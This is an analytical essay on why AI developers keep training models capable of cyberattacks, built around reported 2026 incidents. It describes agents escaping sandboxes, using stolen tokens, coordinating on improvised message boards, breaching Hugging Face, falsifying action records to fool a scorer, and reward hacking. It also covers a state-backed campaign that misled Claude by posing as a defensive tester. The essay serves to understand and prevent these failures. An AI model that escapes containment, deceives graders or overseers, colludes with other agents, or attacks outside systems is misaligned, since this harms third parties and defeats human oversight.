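# AI developers' incentives to keep training and deploying models that can attack outside systems

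## What it means for a developer to permit attacks on third parties

Offensive cyber capability is an AI model's ability to find and exploit weaknesses in software, for instance to read protected files or take over a protected machine. The companies that train frontier models, the most capable AI systems, include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. They build this ability partly on purpose and partly as a side effect of teaching models to program. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had each disclosed that their models had used it against organisations that had not agreed to take part, according to Understanding AI's *Labs are struggling to keep frontier models under control*. Such an organisation is a third party, and a model's unauthorised access to its systems, accounts or data is an intrusion.

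A developer can "permit" intrusions in many ways, from ordering them to skimping on a monitoring tool. Any claim about incentives depends heavily on which is meant, because hardly anyone thinks that AI companies profit from the intrusions themselves. The more plausible worry is that they profit from something else that also leads to intrusions.

### How models acquire the skill and how developers test it

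Attack skill is hard to separate from ordinary programming skill. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, 2026) points out that finding and exploiting a vulnerability resembles software development. Even if a developer deletes all malicious code from the training data, the model may still be able to work out an attack through reasoning.

Security professionals use the same skill lawfully in penetration testing, where the owner of a system asks someone to break into it before a criminal does. Zhuo and colleagues want AI to do this at scale. Tailored attacks used to need experts, whose scarcity protected small targets. An AI agent (a model that runs in a loop and operates software tools by itself) can try thousands of targets cheaply and needs only a few successes to make a profit. They argue that defenders therefore need attacking agents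 of their own, confined to audited practice ranges. The argument is serious, but it depends on confinement, which failed in 2026.

Much of a model's skill comes from reinforcement learning (RL). The developer sets a task, lets the model try it many times, scores each attempt automatically, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The scorer checks only what its designers thought to check. The *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an agent that had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. The agent found a way into the location where the original was stored and copied it. It received the reward, and training then reinforced the behaviour. Researchers use the term "reward hacking" for earning a score in a way the designers did not intend.

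Testing works similarly, except that the score informs the developer and does not change the model. In a capture-the-flag exercise, the tester hides a secret on another machine and tells the model to break in and fetch it, without prescribing a method. The benchmark *ExploitGym* (2026) measures whether models can turn a vulnerability into a working attack. With standard defences disabled, the two best performers, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, solved 157 and 120 tasks within a two-hour limit, out of 898 by OpenAI's count. These figures measure capability (what a model can do when asked), not propensity (how often it attacks something nobody asked it to attack), which varies greatly with the setting. In preliminary experiments after the summer's events, OpenAI found that running its models with the software and instructions of its commercial coding product could reduce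 the rate at which they compromised out-of-scope systems during ExploitGym to under one percent of the baseline.

Developers switch safeguards off for these tests. The versions they sell have classifiers that read a model's inputs and outputs and block prohibited cyber work. Leaving them on would test the classifiers and reveal little about what someone who bypassed them could do. Developers switch off more safeguards in some tests than in others. The models in the evaluations that Anthropic disclosed in July had no classifiers but kept their safety training. Anthropic sometimes also tests "helpful-only" versions, which lack that training.

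The remaining protection is the sandbox, a closed computing environment meant to keep a model's actions away from outside systems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) states that running without safeguards "is safe only if the evaluation is appropriately contained". But sandboxes tend to have some connection to the outside, because agents need resources from it. OpenAI's agents had to install software packages, so the company ran an internal store that fetched packages for them, and the agents used the store to get out of the sandbox.

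### Intrusions that pay and intrusions that come along with a skill

The attacks at issue are those that happen while a developer builds, measures or sells a model's capability. This excludes attacks by a criminal gang that trains its own model or a thief who steals one, but it still covers two quite different situations.

An agent that cannot solve a problem can sometimes score higher by breaking into an outside system and stealing the answer. Infosecurity Magazine lists the conditions that make this likely: the honest route is very hard or impossible, only the final answer counts, the agent has a wide range of tools, and harm to others does not affect the score. In a test, the theft raises the agent's score but gives the developer a false result, which defeats the purpose of the test. Scorers can also withhold credit. The blogger seldo reports in *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't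 they?* that GPT-5.5 captured 210 flags in the ExploitGym trials, but the benchmark's creators counted only 120 because the agent captured the other 90 through vulnerabilities it had not been assigned. A developer would gain from the break-in itself only if it advertised an inflated score or used stolen data, and OpenAI's account describes neither.

In other cases the intrusion is a by-product. The developer wants a model that works for hours without giving up, because long tasks require it, and such a model will sometimes get past a security barrier to finish its task. OpenAI calls the intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, "a byproduct" of its models' attempts to solve the evaluation. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says more generally that cyber evaluations select for persistence and for creativity in working around obstacles.

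The by-product case is the more troubling of the two for incentives because the developer wants to keep the persistence that can lead to attacks. In the other case, the model is rewarded for a stolen answer, and the developer has good reason to want better scoring that can remove that reward.

### Four stances and the records that would show them

A developer can order an intrusion, knowingly allow one, continue after learning of one, or spend too little to prevent one.

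The clearest evidence that a developer ordered an attack would be a prompt, task or reward that names the outside system as the target, or staff using what the model took. *Operational Agency* (2026), a legal paper, proposes inferring intent from the objective a developer optimises its system for, and treating a broad objective that foreseeably leads to harm as a sign of recklessness or negligence. By that test, "solve this exercise" is not an order to attack a third party. Clément Delangue, chief executive of Hugging Face, whose systems were breached, said his company strongly believed there was "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, as reported in The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI is a customer of Hugging Face, so the statement is not entirely neutral, but nothing public contradicts it.

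Knowingly allowing an intrusion means expecting it and going ahead anyway. The evidence for that would be earlier warnings, risk assessments, and the names of those who signed off, and some of it is public. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, called it an open secret among developers that such an incident was coming, and added in a commentary for Fortune (Toner, 2026) that the best engineers still did not know how to prevent one. The ExploitGym paper, which appeared in May 2026 with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, documented by seldo's account that agents go looking for targets beyond the one assigned. The Decoder reports that METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results. This evidence shows that developers could foresee an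 intrusion somewhere, at some time, but not that anyone expected a particular sandbox to fail in a particular week, so "knowingly" seems too strong a word.

When a developer keeps training or deploying a model after learning of an intrusion, whether it permitted later attacks depends on who knew what, when they knew it, and what they stopped. In a letter to Anthropic's chief executive, Greg Casar, a member of the US Congress, asked whether anyone had warned the company, whether anyone had noticed unexpected outbound traffic before the official discovery, who was responsible for reviewing the network logs, and what rules governed escalation to leadership (Casar, 2026). He complained that Anthropic's first reply had left most of this unanswered.

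Spending too little is the hardest stance to prove, because it needs a standard for "enough". *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), another legal paper, cites a familiar standard under which a party is negligent when P × L > B. P is the probability of the harm, L is its size, and B is usually the cost of the precaution that would have prevented it. In an invented example, a batch of tests has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $10 million of damage, and monitoring it properly costs $5,000. The expected harm is $10,000, so the developer ought to pay for the monitoring. The paper defines B more loosely, as the expected utility of the activity, and notes that developers may argue that AI's benefits dwarf even large risks. That argument does not justify skipping the monitoring, because the developer could pay the $5,000 without giving up those benefits.

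American law doesn't follow these categories. One provision of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US statute against hacking, covers a person who intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorisation and thereby recklessly causes damage. In *AI Gone Rogue*, Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) suggest that a prosecutor could call it reckless to run a highly capable model on hacking tasks with safeguards deliberately off and some connection to outside systems. The prosecutor would still have to prove that someone intended the access, because recklessness in that provision applies only to the damage. No court has decided how to measure intent when an AI system did the accessing.

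The security writer Bruce Schneier thinks the obstacle is smaller than it looks. In *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), he asks why nobody has charged OpenAI, and how its case differs from that of the Morris worm, a self-replicating program that spread through university, government and military computers and whose author was convicted. One difference seems to matter. Robert Morris released his program onto the network himself, while OpenAI put its models in an environment that was supposed to contain them. British law may have a gap here too. The law firm Mishcon de Reya observes that the Computer Misuse Act 1990 leaves open whether negligently or recklessly releasing a harmful system should be an offence.

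### Where the distinctions come under strain

An authorised penetration test is an attack that somebody ordered, but it wrongs nobody, because the system's owner has consented and a scope lists which systems the tester may touch and which actions it may take. Ordering an attack is therefore an offence only when the target has not agreed to it. A test becomes an intrusion as soon as the agent leaves the scope, even if the person who wrote its instructions did not intend that.

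A harder case is a test that someone has connected to the internet by mistake. Anthropic told its models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but they had access because of a misunderstanding with an outside contractor. Nobody ordered an attack on a real company and, by Anthropic's account, nobody knew of the open connection. The company can still be accused of doing too little to prevent the attack, and its own description is fairly damaging on this point. The prompts set no limits on where to look for the flag. Anthropic thinks a clear statement of scope would probably have kept Claude off the internet, and adding one to a prompt takes almost no effort. There was also time to notice the problem, since Anthropic later estimated that each run involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work.

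In that later assessment, the company also withdrew its first reading of the events as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models. It now attributes "recklessness" and biased reasoning to the models themselves. A model is reckless in this sense if it keeps pursuing its task although this could do harm. That alone does not show that the developer was reckless, which would mean that its staff disregarded a risk they knew about. But Anthropic says it had seen milder forms of this behavior before, which leaves it less excuse for relying on a single layer of containment.

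OpenAI staff also saw a warning and did not pass it on. Around May 26, 2026, an OpenAI team noticed agents leaving one another messages and reaching the internet when they should not have. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to a cyber evaluation, and the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. On July 5 responders found that agents had taken administrator control of an internal server. They took the server offline and fixed the faults they knew of, and cyber evaluations resumed on July 7. The intrusion into Hugging Face began four days later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes OpenAI as having missed and failed to act on several signs. OpenAI says the significance of the agents' communication was not apparent to the leaders responsible for incident response.

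Which stance OpenAI took depends on whose knowledge counts as the company's. Under the "collective knowledge" doctrine that *Operational Agency* describes, a court can combine what different employees knew, even if no single person knew all of it. On that view, OpenAI knew by early July that its agents were defeating their containment, and it carried on. But it knew only of a breach of its own systems. By its own account, it did not connect its models with an attack on an outside company until July 20, and it then began shutting the evaluation down. On these facts, OpenAI continued after learning of the containment breach, but not after learning of the attack on a third party. The failure to escalate also counts as spending too little, since developers pay for staff attention. Anthropic admits to a similar failure in its training. Human reviewers dismissed some flawed RL tasks that automated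 monitors had flagged, and the tasks stayed in use longer than they should have.

The last case involves a customer. In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected an espionage campaign that used Claude Code, its programming agent, against about thirty targets, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes it with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which the company labelled GTG-1002, as the law firm Paul, Weiss notes. The operators chose the targets, split the attack into small tasks that each looked innocent, and told Claude that it worked for a legitimate security firm doing defensive testing. Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work, with perhaps four to six human decisions per campaign. The campaign succeeded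 in a small number of cases, and Claude sometimes invented credentials or claimed that public information was secret. These figures all come from Anthropic, the only party that could see the logs.

The spies ordered the attacks here, so the developer's responsibility depends on what it had done to stop them and how it responded. Over ten days Anthropic banned accounts, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities, but it did not withdraw the product. A developer in this position can plead that the customer's deliberate act broke the chain of causation. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* would allow the plea only where the customer got past the safeguards by sophisticated means, since otherwise a company could keep its safeguards weak and blame whoever got past them. Posing as a penetration tester is not obviously sophisticated. It works because an honest tester and a spy can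 type the same request, so the model cannot tell from the conversation whether the target has consented.

Anthropic has asked itself why it should keep developing and releasing models that can attack outside systems, and answered that the abilities attackers use are also crucial for defence. This amounts to accepting that some misuse will happen, as a carmaker accepts that some people will use its cars to flee crimes, while acting against each case it discovers.

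### The argument in four premises

None of the developers in the cases above wanted third parties to be attacked, and the argument about incentives does not depend on any developer wanting this.

1. Training a model for skills that people value, such as persistence and programming, also raises the chance that it will intrude on third parties.
2. Those skills earn the developer money and standing.
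3. The developer pays only part of the harm that an intrusion causes.
4. A developer that stops alone loses ground to its rivals.

The conclusion is that developers will go on building, running and selling such models for longer than is good for everyone else.

The third premise concerns an externality, a cost that falls on people other than those who decide on an activity and profit from it. In the invented test from earlier, the expected harm is $10,000. If the developer expects to pay a fifth of any damage, its own expected cost is only $2,000. Ordinary budgeting, without any malice, will then lead it to turn down $5,000 worth of monitoring, even though that monitoring would be well worth the price to society as a whole.

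The fourth premise is one reason even a conscientious developer might carry on. Anthropic distinguishes pacing within a company, which the company decides for itself, from pacing across the field, which Anthropic says requires government and industry to coordinate to guard against a race to the bottom. Understanding AI raises the possibility that competition will push developers to weaken the guardrails on the models they sell.

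For each additional month the developer continues, let *b* be what it earns, *r* the ground it would lose to rivals by stopping, *h* the expected harm to third parties, and *s* the share of that harm the developer pays for. The developer continues as long as *b* + *r* > *s* × *h*. Everyone else bears the rest of the harm, (1 − *s*) × *h*, and receives some benefit *e* from better software and stronger defences, so they are worse off when (1 − *s*) × *h* > *e*. The conclusion holds when both inequalities are true, because the developer then continues even though everyone else is worse off.

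If the first premise is false, a developer can have the skill without the intrusions, and *h* shrinks towards zero. If developers pay for all the damage they cause, *s* equals one and no harm goes uncompensated. The fourth premise is less essential than it looks, because even without rivals, when *r* is zero, a developer may still go on too long if *b* is large and *s* is small. All four premises could be true and the conclusion still false, because none of them involves *e*. Anthropic, in its answer after the espionage campaign, and Zhuo and colleagues, in their case for agents that attack, are in effect claiming that *e* is large.

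## The intrusions disclosed in 2026

The attack on Hugging Face has the fullest public record of any intrusion in 2026. Hugging Face and OpenAI both published timelines, and OpenAI let outside researchers read what its agents wrote to themselves and to one another while they worked. The attack took place over three days in July, at the end of about two months in which agents repeatedly escaped their confinement.

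### Agents leave one another notes

The first problems arose when agents needed files they could not reach. On May 8, during a training run, an agent had to fill in a spreadsheet using documents on Google Drive, but it had no internet access. OpenAI says it did not mean to set an impossible task. The agent tried to get out through the internal store that supplied software packages, failed, and left a stray file behind. On May 12, another agent, which lacked a protein database, left a note in the store asking whoever had the file to upload it. From May 13, other agents found such notes and added their own, and the store became a message board. The agents could do this without breaking into anything because OpenAI had given them all the same login.

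The first contact with Hugging Face was also on May 13, when an agent with internet access searched the site for the same database, using a Hugging Face user's access token that was already public. On May 26, agents in a different research run found six such tokens, used them to create a repository on the site, and passed web traffic through it. OpenAI has no evidence that this activity is connected with the July attack. But these were still intrusions, though small ones, because the leaked tokens belonged to other people. They took place about eight weeks before the intrusion that Hugging Face noticed.

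The OpenAI team that spotted agents' messages and forbidden internet access around May 26 saw at least part of this. It is unclear whether the team also saw agents using other people's tokens. If it did, someone at OpenAI knew about unauthorised access to a third party well before July.

On June 26, agents working on ExploitGym, the hacking benchmark, took administrator control of the package store, and they used it until July 4. The monitoring alert of June 27, after which on-call staff let the run continue, came less than a day after the agents gained control. Late on July 4, the agents' traffic overloaded the store and took it out of service. Responders investigating the outage found the break-in the next day.

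OpenAI rebuilt the store, took the shared login away from new research runs, blocked the routes it had identified, and reported the flaw to JFrog, which makes the store's software. The new store went online early on July 6. But agents were still looking for other routes, and less than two days later they were on the public internet again. Within a day they had a new message board. Some of these agents came from a model that had been in training while the first board was open.

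### Three days inside Hugging Face

Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, later reconstructed the agents' side of the attack. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym tasks after approving a restart on July 7. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 found the new message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on it by July 13. About 700 agents took part in the attack.

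Around 95 percent of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, but without the filters that customers' versions have.

On July 10 an agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset and shared them on the board. Early the next morning an agent extracted credentials for Hugging Face's live systems from one of the company's servers, and that afternoon another agent ran its own commands there. In under 13 hours the agents went from one compromised machine to administrator-level access in several groups of servers. They specialised, and a few assigned work to the others.

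According to OpenAI, the agents ran code on 41 of the workers that process datasets for Hugging Face, collected credentials for its cloud accounts, private network and messaging platform, copied some private data, and downloaded four private code repositories. One agent also changed a private repository and proposed the change for inclusion, but the change never went into a release. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no sign of tampering with public models or datasets, and the company checked the software it distributes and found it clean.

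The agents had far more access than they are known to have used for harm. Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who worked on the company's post-mortem, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously. That offers some reassurance about this attack but little about future ones, because the agents could have done much more damage.

Besides attacking Hugging Face, the agents broke into an application run by a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, and used it as a base for the attack. Modal says its own platform was not compromised. The agents also used a leaked login to take over an account at a service that OpenAI calls only "Organization 1", and kept tools and stolen credentials there. OpenAI has found no evidence of effects on the service beyond that account.

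OpenAI staff made no recorded decision to stop the attack. At about 01:30 UTC on July 12, a large share of the agents, including the leading coordinators, stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues do not know why, but they suspect that an outside process ended the runs, since the agents had not been discussing a shared deadline. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on July 13.

### Who found out, and when

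Hugging Face discovered the break-in through its own automated monitoring. On July 16 it announced that an autonomous AI system had attacked it and that it had reported the attack to law enforcement, but it did not know whose model was responsible. Its investigators first tried to use commercial AI models to go through more than 17,000 recorded events, but the providers' safeguards blocked the work because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The investigators then switched to an open-weight model, which anyone can download, and ran it on their own machines. The attacking agents had been running without the filters that blocked the investigators.

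The first contact OpenAI records was on July 17, when it asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data.

Two days later OpenAI's monitoring flagged strange activity in its research systems. Agents running on yet another internal model had found material left over from the earlier break-in, used it to regain administrator control of the package store, and moved into OpenAI's cloud systems. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs the same day, before they had connected the runs with Hugging Face. On July 20 they found Hugging Face credentials among the files in the Organization 1 account and asked the company to cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled two of them while responding to its own breach. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, the programmer and blogger Willison identifies this exchange as when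 OpenAI realised that the two breaches were the same incident.

Nine days had passed since the agents first got into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI told Hugging Face promptly after finding out, and told the public a day later. But OpenAI might have taken much longer to find out if Hugging Face had not noticed the attack first.

Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that OpenAI had described a separate incident the day before, in which an unreleased model escaped a sandbox and posted to GitHub, a site where programmers share code. OpenAI paused the model. The escape was another failure of containment, though posting on a public site isn't obviously an intrusion.

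The first public account of the Hugging Face attack gave few details. *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026) quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, calling the attack "a significant security incident". The Record noted that OpenAI had not said what data the agents accessed or how long they had access before anyone detected them, and that Hugging Face described a materially different route into its systems. Fortune (2026) reported that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, avoided journalists' questions at a press event on July 23, saying the company was still investigating. OpenAI (2026) promised a technical report in its public notice and added on July 29 that METR and Redwood were assessing the models' behaviour.

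The August technical report was much more forthcoming. In it, OpenAI admits that some early signals could, in hindsight, have triggered an earlier response. OpenAI now runs automated monitors that read the reasoning its models write out as they work. It estimates that the present system, had it been running in July, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate bears directly on whether OpenAI had spent enough on prevention.

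OpenAI already had monitoring of this kind and thought it worth using, but mostly on internal coding agents and not on research runs. It is easier to build an alarm for an attack that has already happened, so this evidence should be discounted somewhat. Even so, it is the best evidence so far that a known measure would have given OpenAI time to stop the intrusion.

### What the agents were after

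The obvious explanation is that the agents were trying to steal the answers to their test. Hugging Face reached roughly this view from its own logs. In the timeline that Schneier quotes, the company describes the whole intrusion as an attempt to cheat by an agent that had guessed the site might host reference solutions. OpenAI also writes that the agents tried to cheat by finding solutions online.

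Wijk and colleagues agree that it was cheating, but they give a different and stranger account of what the agents hoped to gain.

Many of the agents had tasks they could not do. In each ExploitGym task, an agent must break into a program through one specified weakness, but ExploitGym estimates that for roughly 30 to 40 percent of the programs, that weakness does not make a break-in possible. By OpenAI's count, there are 198 tasks out of 898 that no model has ever solved, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

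Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the secret flags without solving their tasks. They could have submitted these flags and received full marks, because OpenAI was not checking how flags were obtained. But the agents had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that a scorer would review the record of their actions and reject any flag obtained by the wrong route.

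Hundreds of agents therefore tried to fool a scorer that did not exist. Some tried to replace the target programs with easier ones, others tried to alter the records of their own actions, and others looked for information on how the scoring worked. They targeted Hugging Face mainly because it might hold records of other ExploitGym runs that could help them learn about the scorer. Another reason, for one of the main organisers, was that Hugging Face's servers might be connected to the test's target machines. Answer keys interested the agents less because many were already confident that their tasks had no legitimate solution.

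The board let agents do some things that none could have done alone. Agents with little working time left ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own attempts so that others could learn from the results, and "recruiters" pressured them to volunteer. Agents agreed on who could change shared files and gave one another the right to object. After one posted under another's name by mistake, some began to sign their messages cryptographically. But the coordination was often poor. One agent announced a risky step, waited about forty seconds for objections, and went ahead when none arrived.

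The agents had been clearly told that they should use only the specified weakness and that any other approach would fail. In their written reasoning, they acknowledged that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task and unethical, but they joined in because it would help the group. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90 percent took part. The agents' written reasoning counts against a suggestion in Fortune's July coverage that the models may not have considered their actions cheating.

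In about 7 percent of the transcripts, the agents had falsified records so that a command appeared to have produced something it had not. All the examples the researchers found were small tests, and in the reasoning they saw, the agents aimed to deceive the automated scorer, not OpenAI's staff. But staff rely on the same kind of records to find out what an agent has done, and the researchers could not rule out having missed subtler changes.

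They can judge the agents' motives better than Hugging Face can, because they had about 1,300 transcripts that include the agents' reasoning, while Hugging Face could see only what the agents did on its systems. But they couldn't read that much text in their six days at OpenAI, so they gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had carried out the attack. They warn that it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about. Their account is probably right in outline, but the finer details deserve more caution.

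If this account is right, better scoring is only a partial remedy. A scorer that rejects stolen answers can discourage agents from stealing them, but these agents expected such a scorer, which led them to search more widely for a way around it. Without the impossible tasks, they would have had much less reason to search.

### Anthropic's cases and tests that outsiders ran

Anthropic disclosed three intrusions in July and a fourth in September. OpenAI's agents had to defeat several controls to get out, whereas Anthropic's models, in the July cases, could go online through the connection that was open by mistake.

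The instructions also differed. Anthropic's lacked the statement of scope that the company thinks would probably have prevented the intrusions. The Hugging Face attack gives some reason to doubt this, because hundreds of agents there disregarded instructions that restricted their method. The comparison is imperfect, since a rule about which weakness to use differs from a rule about which systems to leave alone. OpenAI's later experiments with its commercial product's instructions and software suggest that wording can help a good deal, but a developer would be unwise to rely on it alone.

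When Anthropic's staff could first have known is what Casar, the member of Congress, tried to establish in his letter.

The cases involving Meta's and Google's models arose in tests run by Irregular, an AI security firm. When an outside firm runs a test, the developer may not control the network connection or see the logs in real time. News of an intrusion may then have to pass from the tester to the developer before it reaches the victim. The test environments may also have been a weak spot, since one firm's tests led to cases at two competing developers, but the models still went where they should not have.

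The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, had a similar incident during runs on the live internet from July 25 to 28. The runs began four days after OpenAI publicly disclosed the Hugging Face incident, so testers could have foreseen the danger. Such tests are still defensible, because a sealed environment cannot fully show how agents treat systems that belong to strangers. Wijk and colleagues link to an incident report by the institute when they mention that other companies' agents have also improvised message boards, so this behavior does not seem limited to OpenAI's models.

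Another of the year's cases concerned the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The third parties involved therefore include public services as well as technology companies with their own security teams.

### Where the cases fall among the four stances

No public evidence in the OpenAI or Anthropic cases shows that a developer ordered or wanted an attack on a third party. OpenAI's instructions directed its agents away from Hugging Face, and the attack spoiled the measurement the company was trying to make. OpenAI withheld some context about how it had trained and used the internal model, but Wijk and colleagues state that, except where they note otherwise, the company removed nothing important to their conclusions.

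The claim that OpenAI knowingly allowed the attack has to rest on inference. The documents show repeated warnings between May and July 5, and a restart two days after the last one. A critic can infer that OpenAI had accepted the risk of an attack on someone else. But the documents also show staff repairing the faults they had found and reporting one to the software's maker, which is more consistent with their believing they had solved the problem. They were wrong, and had reason to be more suspicious than they were.

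OpenAI's responders were already shutting down the runs the day before they linked those runs to the Hugging Face intrusion. The company also paused the model that had posted to GitHub.

OpenAI and Anthropic are best described as having invested too little in prevention. OpenAI left its reasoning monitors off most research runs, and Anthropic relied on a single layer of containment that nobody had properly checked. The same description is the natural starting point for the Meta and Google cases, though Irregular may share the responsibility. The UK institute is not a developer, and the question about its runs is whether it took enough care after choosing to use the live internet. In the Medicare case, too, a finding of anything worse than carelessness would need evidence that staff expected the intrusion, or knew of it and carried on.

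Two unanswered questions could change the assessment of OpenAI. The first is whether the team that noticed forbidden internet access in May also saw agents using Hugging Face users' tokens. If it did, the company carried on after learning of access to a third party's accounts. The second is what the people who approved the restart on July 7 had heard about the message board. OpenAI is still reviewing how it handled the warnings.

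## Whether training for useful skills also rewards breaking in

The first premise is that training models for useful skills also rewards them for breaking in. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI reviewed millions of its models' training and evaluation attempts to find out where the behaviour came from. The findings support the premise, at least for the models it was training that spring. The evidence from its newer models is less clear, because they are better at hacking but also, on OpenAI's own tests, much better at staying in scope.

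### How a faulty task becomes a lesson

The problem often begins when a model cannot complete a task in the intended way. In one of OpenAI's examples, an agent had to publish a post on a practice social media site and make it show a particular "updated" time, but the site's interface had no way to set the time. The agent searched its surroundings and discovered that its browser had far more power over the machine than it needed. It used that power to take full control of the machine and change the time. The agent received the reward, which can make this kind of search more likely on later tasks.

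Although the agent had attacked only its own practice machine, it had learned to treat a missing tool as a reason to take over that machine.

Faulty tasks matter so much because a model may be able to score on them only by breaking in. Many RL methods compare each attempt with the average of other attempts at the same task and strengthen whatever the above-average attempts did. Suppose a model tries an impossible task 100 times. In 98 attempts it works honestly and scores zero, and in the other two it breaks into the machine that holds the answer and scores one. The average is 0.02, so training strengthens only the break-ins. If the task were solvable, and 50 honest attempts and two break-ins succeeded, all 52 would be equally far above the average, and about 96 percent of the reinforcement would go to honest work.

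If the model fails to find a way in on all 100 attempts, every attempt scores zero and the model learns nothing from the task. A developer can therefore leave a faulty task in its training set for a long time without harm, until a model becomes skilled enough to exploit the fault. This is one way that making a model more capable can also make it more inclined to break in.

### What OpenAI found in its training runs

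OpenAI reviewed its models' written reasoning and actions and found that cheating had risen over the training runs that contributed to the Hugging Face attack. In one run behind the main attacking model, agents also probed the surrounding infrastructure increasingly often, especially when the tools or internet access they expected were missing or broken.

Most of the cheating was fairly mild. Agents usually found answers on public websites or in a project's version history, the record of its earlier states. OpenAI points out that finding a shortcut can be what a developer wants from an intelligent agent, which makes it hard to separate acceptable shortcuts from cheating during training. For example, a programmer who finds that someone has already solved a problem saves time. A grader that rewards resourcefulness will therefore sometimes reward cheating too.

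OpenAI also trains its models to divide up work and communicate through an official collaboration tool. In rare cases, agents in training left messages for one another in shared infrastructure when the tool was switched off, and training reinforced this too. OpenAI believes the habit carried over from tasks that rewarded cooperation. In the run it examined, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly level, but serious cases, such as agents passing one another data they should not have shared, rose sharply. This seems to be the most direct support for the premise, because agents used a skill OpenAI had deliberately taught them in a way it did not want.

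The evidence is limited because OpenAI analysed its own data and searched for behaviour it already knew about. Its graph of probing covers only part of one run. OpenAI reports no comparison run with the faulty tasks repaired, so the rise in probing does not by itself prove that the rewards caused it. Still, OpenAI found cases in which agents were rewarded for going out of bounds, and it would be surprising if those rewards had no effect.

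OpenAI describes the Hugging Face attack as an outlier that needed a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents. But it also says that keeping every faulty task out of a large training run is difficult, so impossible tasks, at least, are probably common.

### Persistence and the tasks that nobody solved

Tasks that no model has solved make up 22 percent of the ExploitGym benchmark but 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one.

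Agents that could work longer were also more likely to probe their sandbox and eventually join the message board. OpenAI gave its agents a range of reasoning budgets, some far larger than its products allow, to find the limits of what the models could do. Hard tasks take longer, so the effects of time and difficulty are hard to separate completely. But because OpenAI set the budgets itself, difficulty is less likely to explain the whole pattern.

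OpenAI calls models that can work for long periods "crucial for solving complex tasks", and it found that its models rarely gave up on any ExploitGym task. Persistence often helps a model find a legitimate solution, but it also gives the model time to try more improper routes when those are the only ones left. Neither the model nor the developer can easily tell whether a legitimate solution exists, since an unsolved task may be impossible or just too hard for today's models.

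### What it costs to stop paying for shortcuts

One remedy is to punish shortcuts. Suppose a shortcut scores 1 if the grader misses it and −*c* if the grader catches it, which happens with probability *d*. An honest attempt at an impossible task scores 0. The shortcut's average score is (1 − *d*) − *d* × *c*, so training discourages it only if the penalty *c* is larger than (1 − *d*)/*d*. If the grader only withholds credit, *c* is zero, and shortcuts remain worth trying unless the grader catches every one. A grader that catches a fifth of them needs a penalty more than four times the reward for success.

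Heavy penalties are risky because graders make mistakes. A model that is heavily penalized for an ingenious but legitimate solution may stop looking for others. A developer could instead reward the model for reporting that a task cannot be done. But unless someone knows which tasks are impossible, the model may learn to give up on hard ones when the developer wanted it to persist.

Repairing the tasks avoids this trade-off, but it is laborious. OpenAI says it tries to do so, and blames unstable infrastructure, subtle misconfigurations and the scale of its runs for the faults that remain. Even carefully designed tasks can have faults. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built Zero Energy, a simulated company network, with help from a security firm, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber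 range* (2026), a mistake in the network settings still let models reach protected systems without first taking over the machines meant to block the way. AISI was running a test and disclosed the fault. In a training run, the same mistake could have rewarded a model for taking an unplanned route.

This gives developers a reason not to look for faulty tasks. Finding them takes staff time and money and may lower the scores, since attempts that used to count as successes no longer do. If nobody looks, the scores keep rising, and an unnoticed shortcut looks like progress. Anthropic's reviewers dismissed some of the flawed tasks that automated monitors had flagged, and they may simply have made errors of judgement. But a developer in a hurry has little reason to make such reviews stricter.

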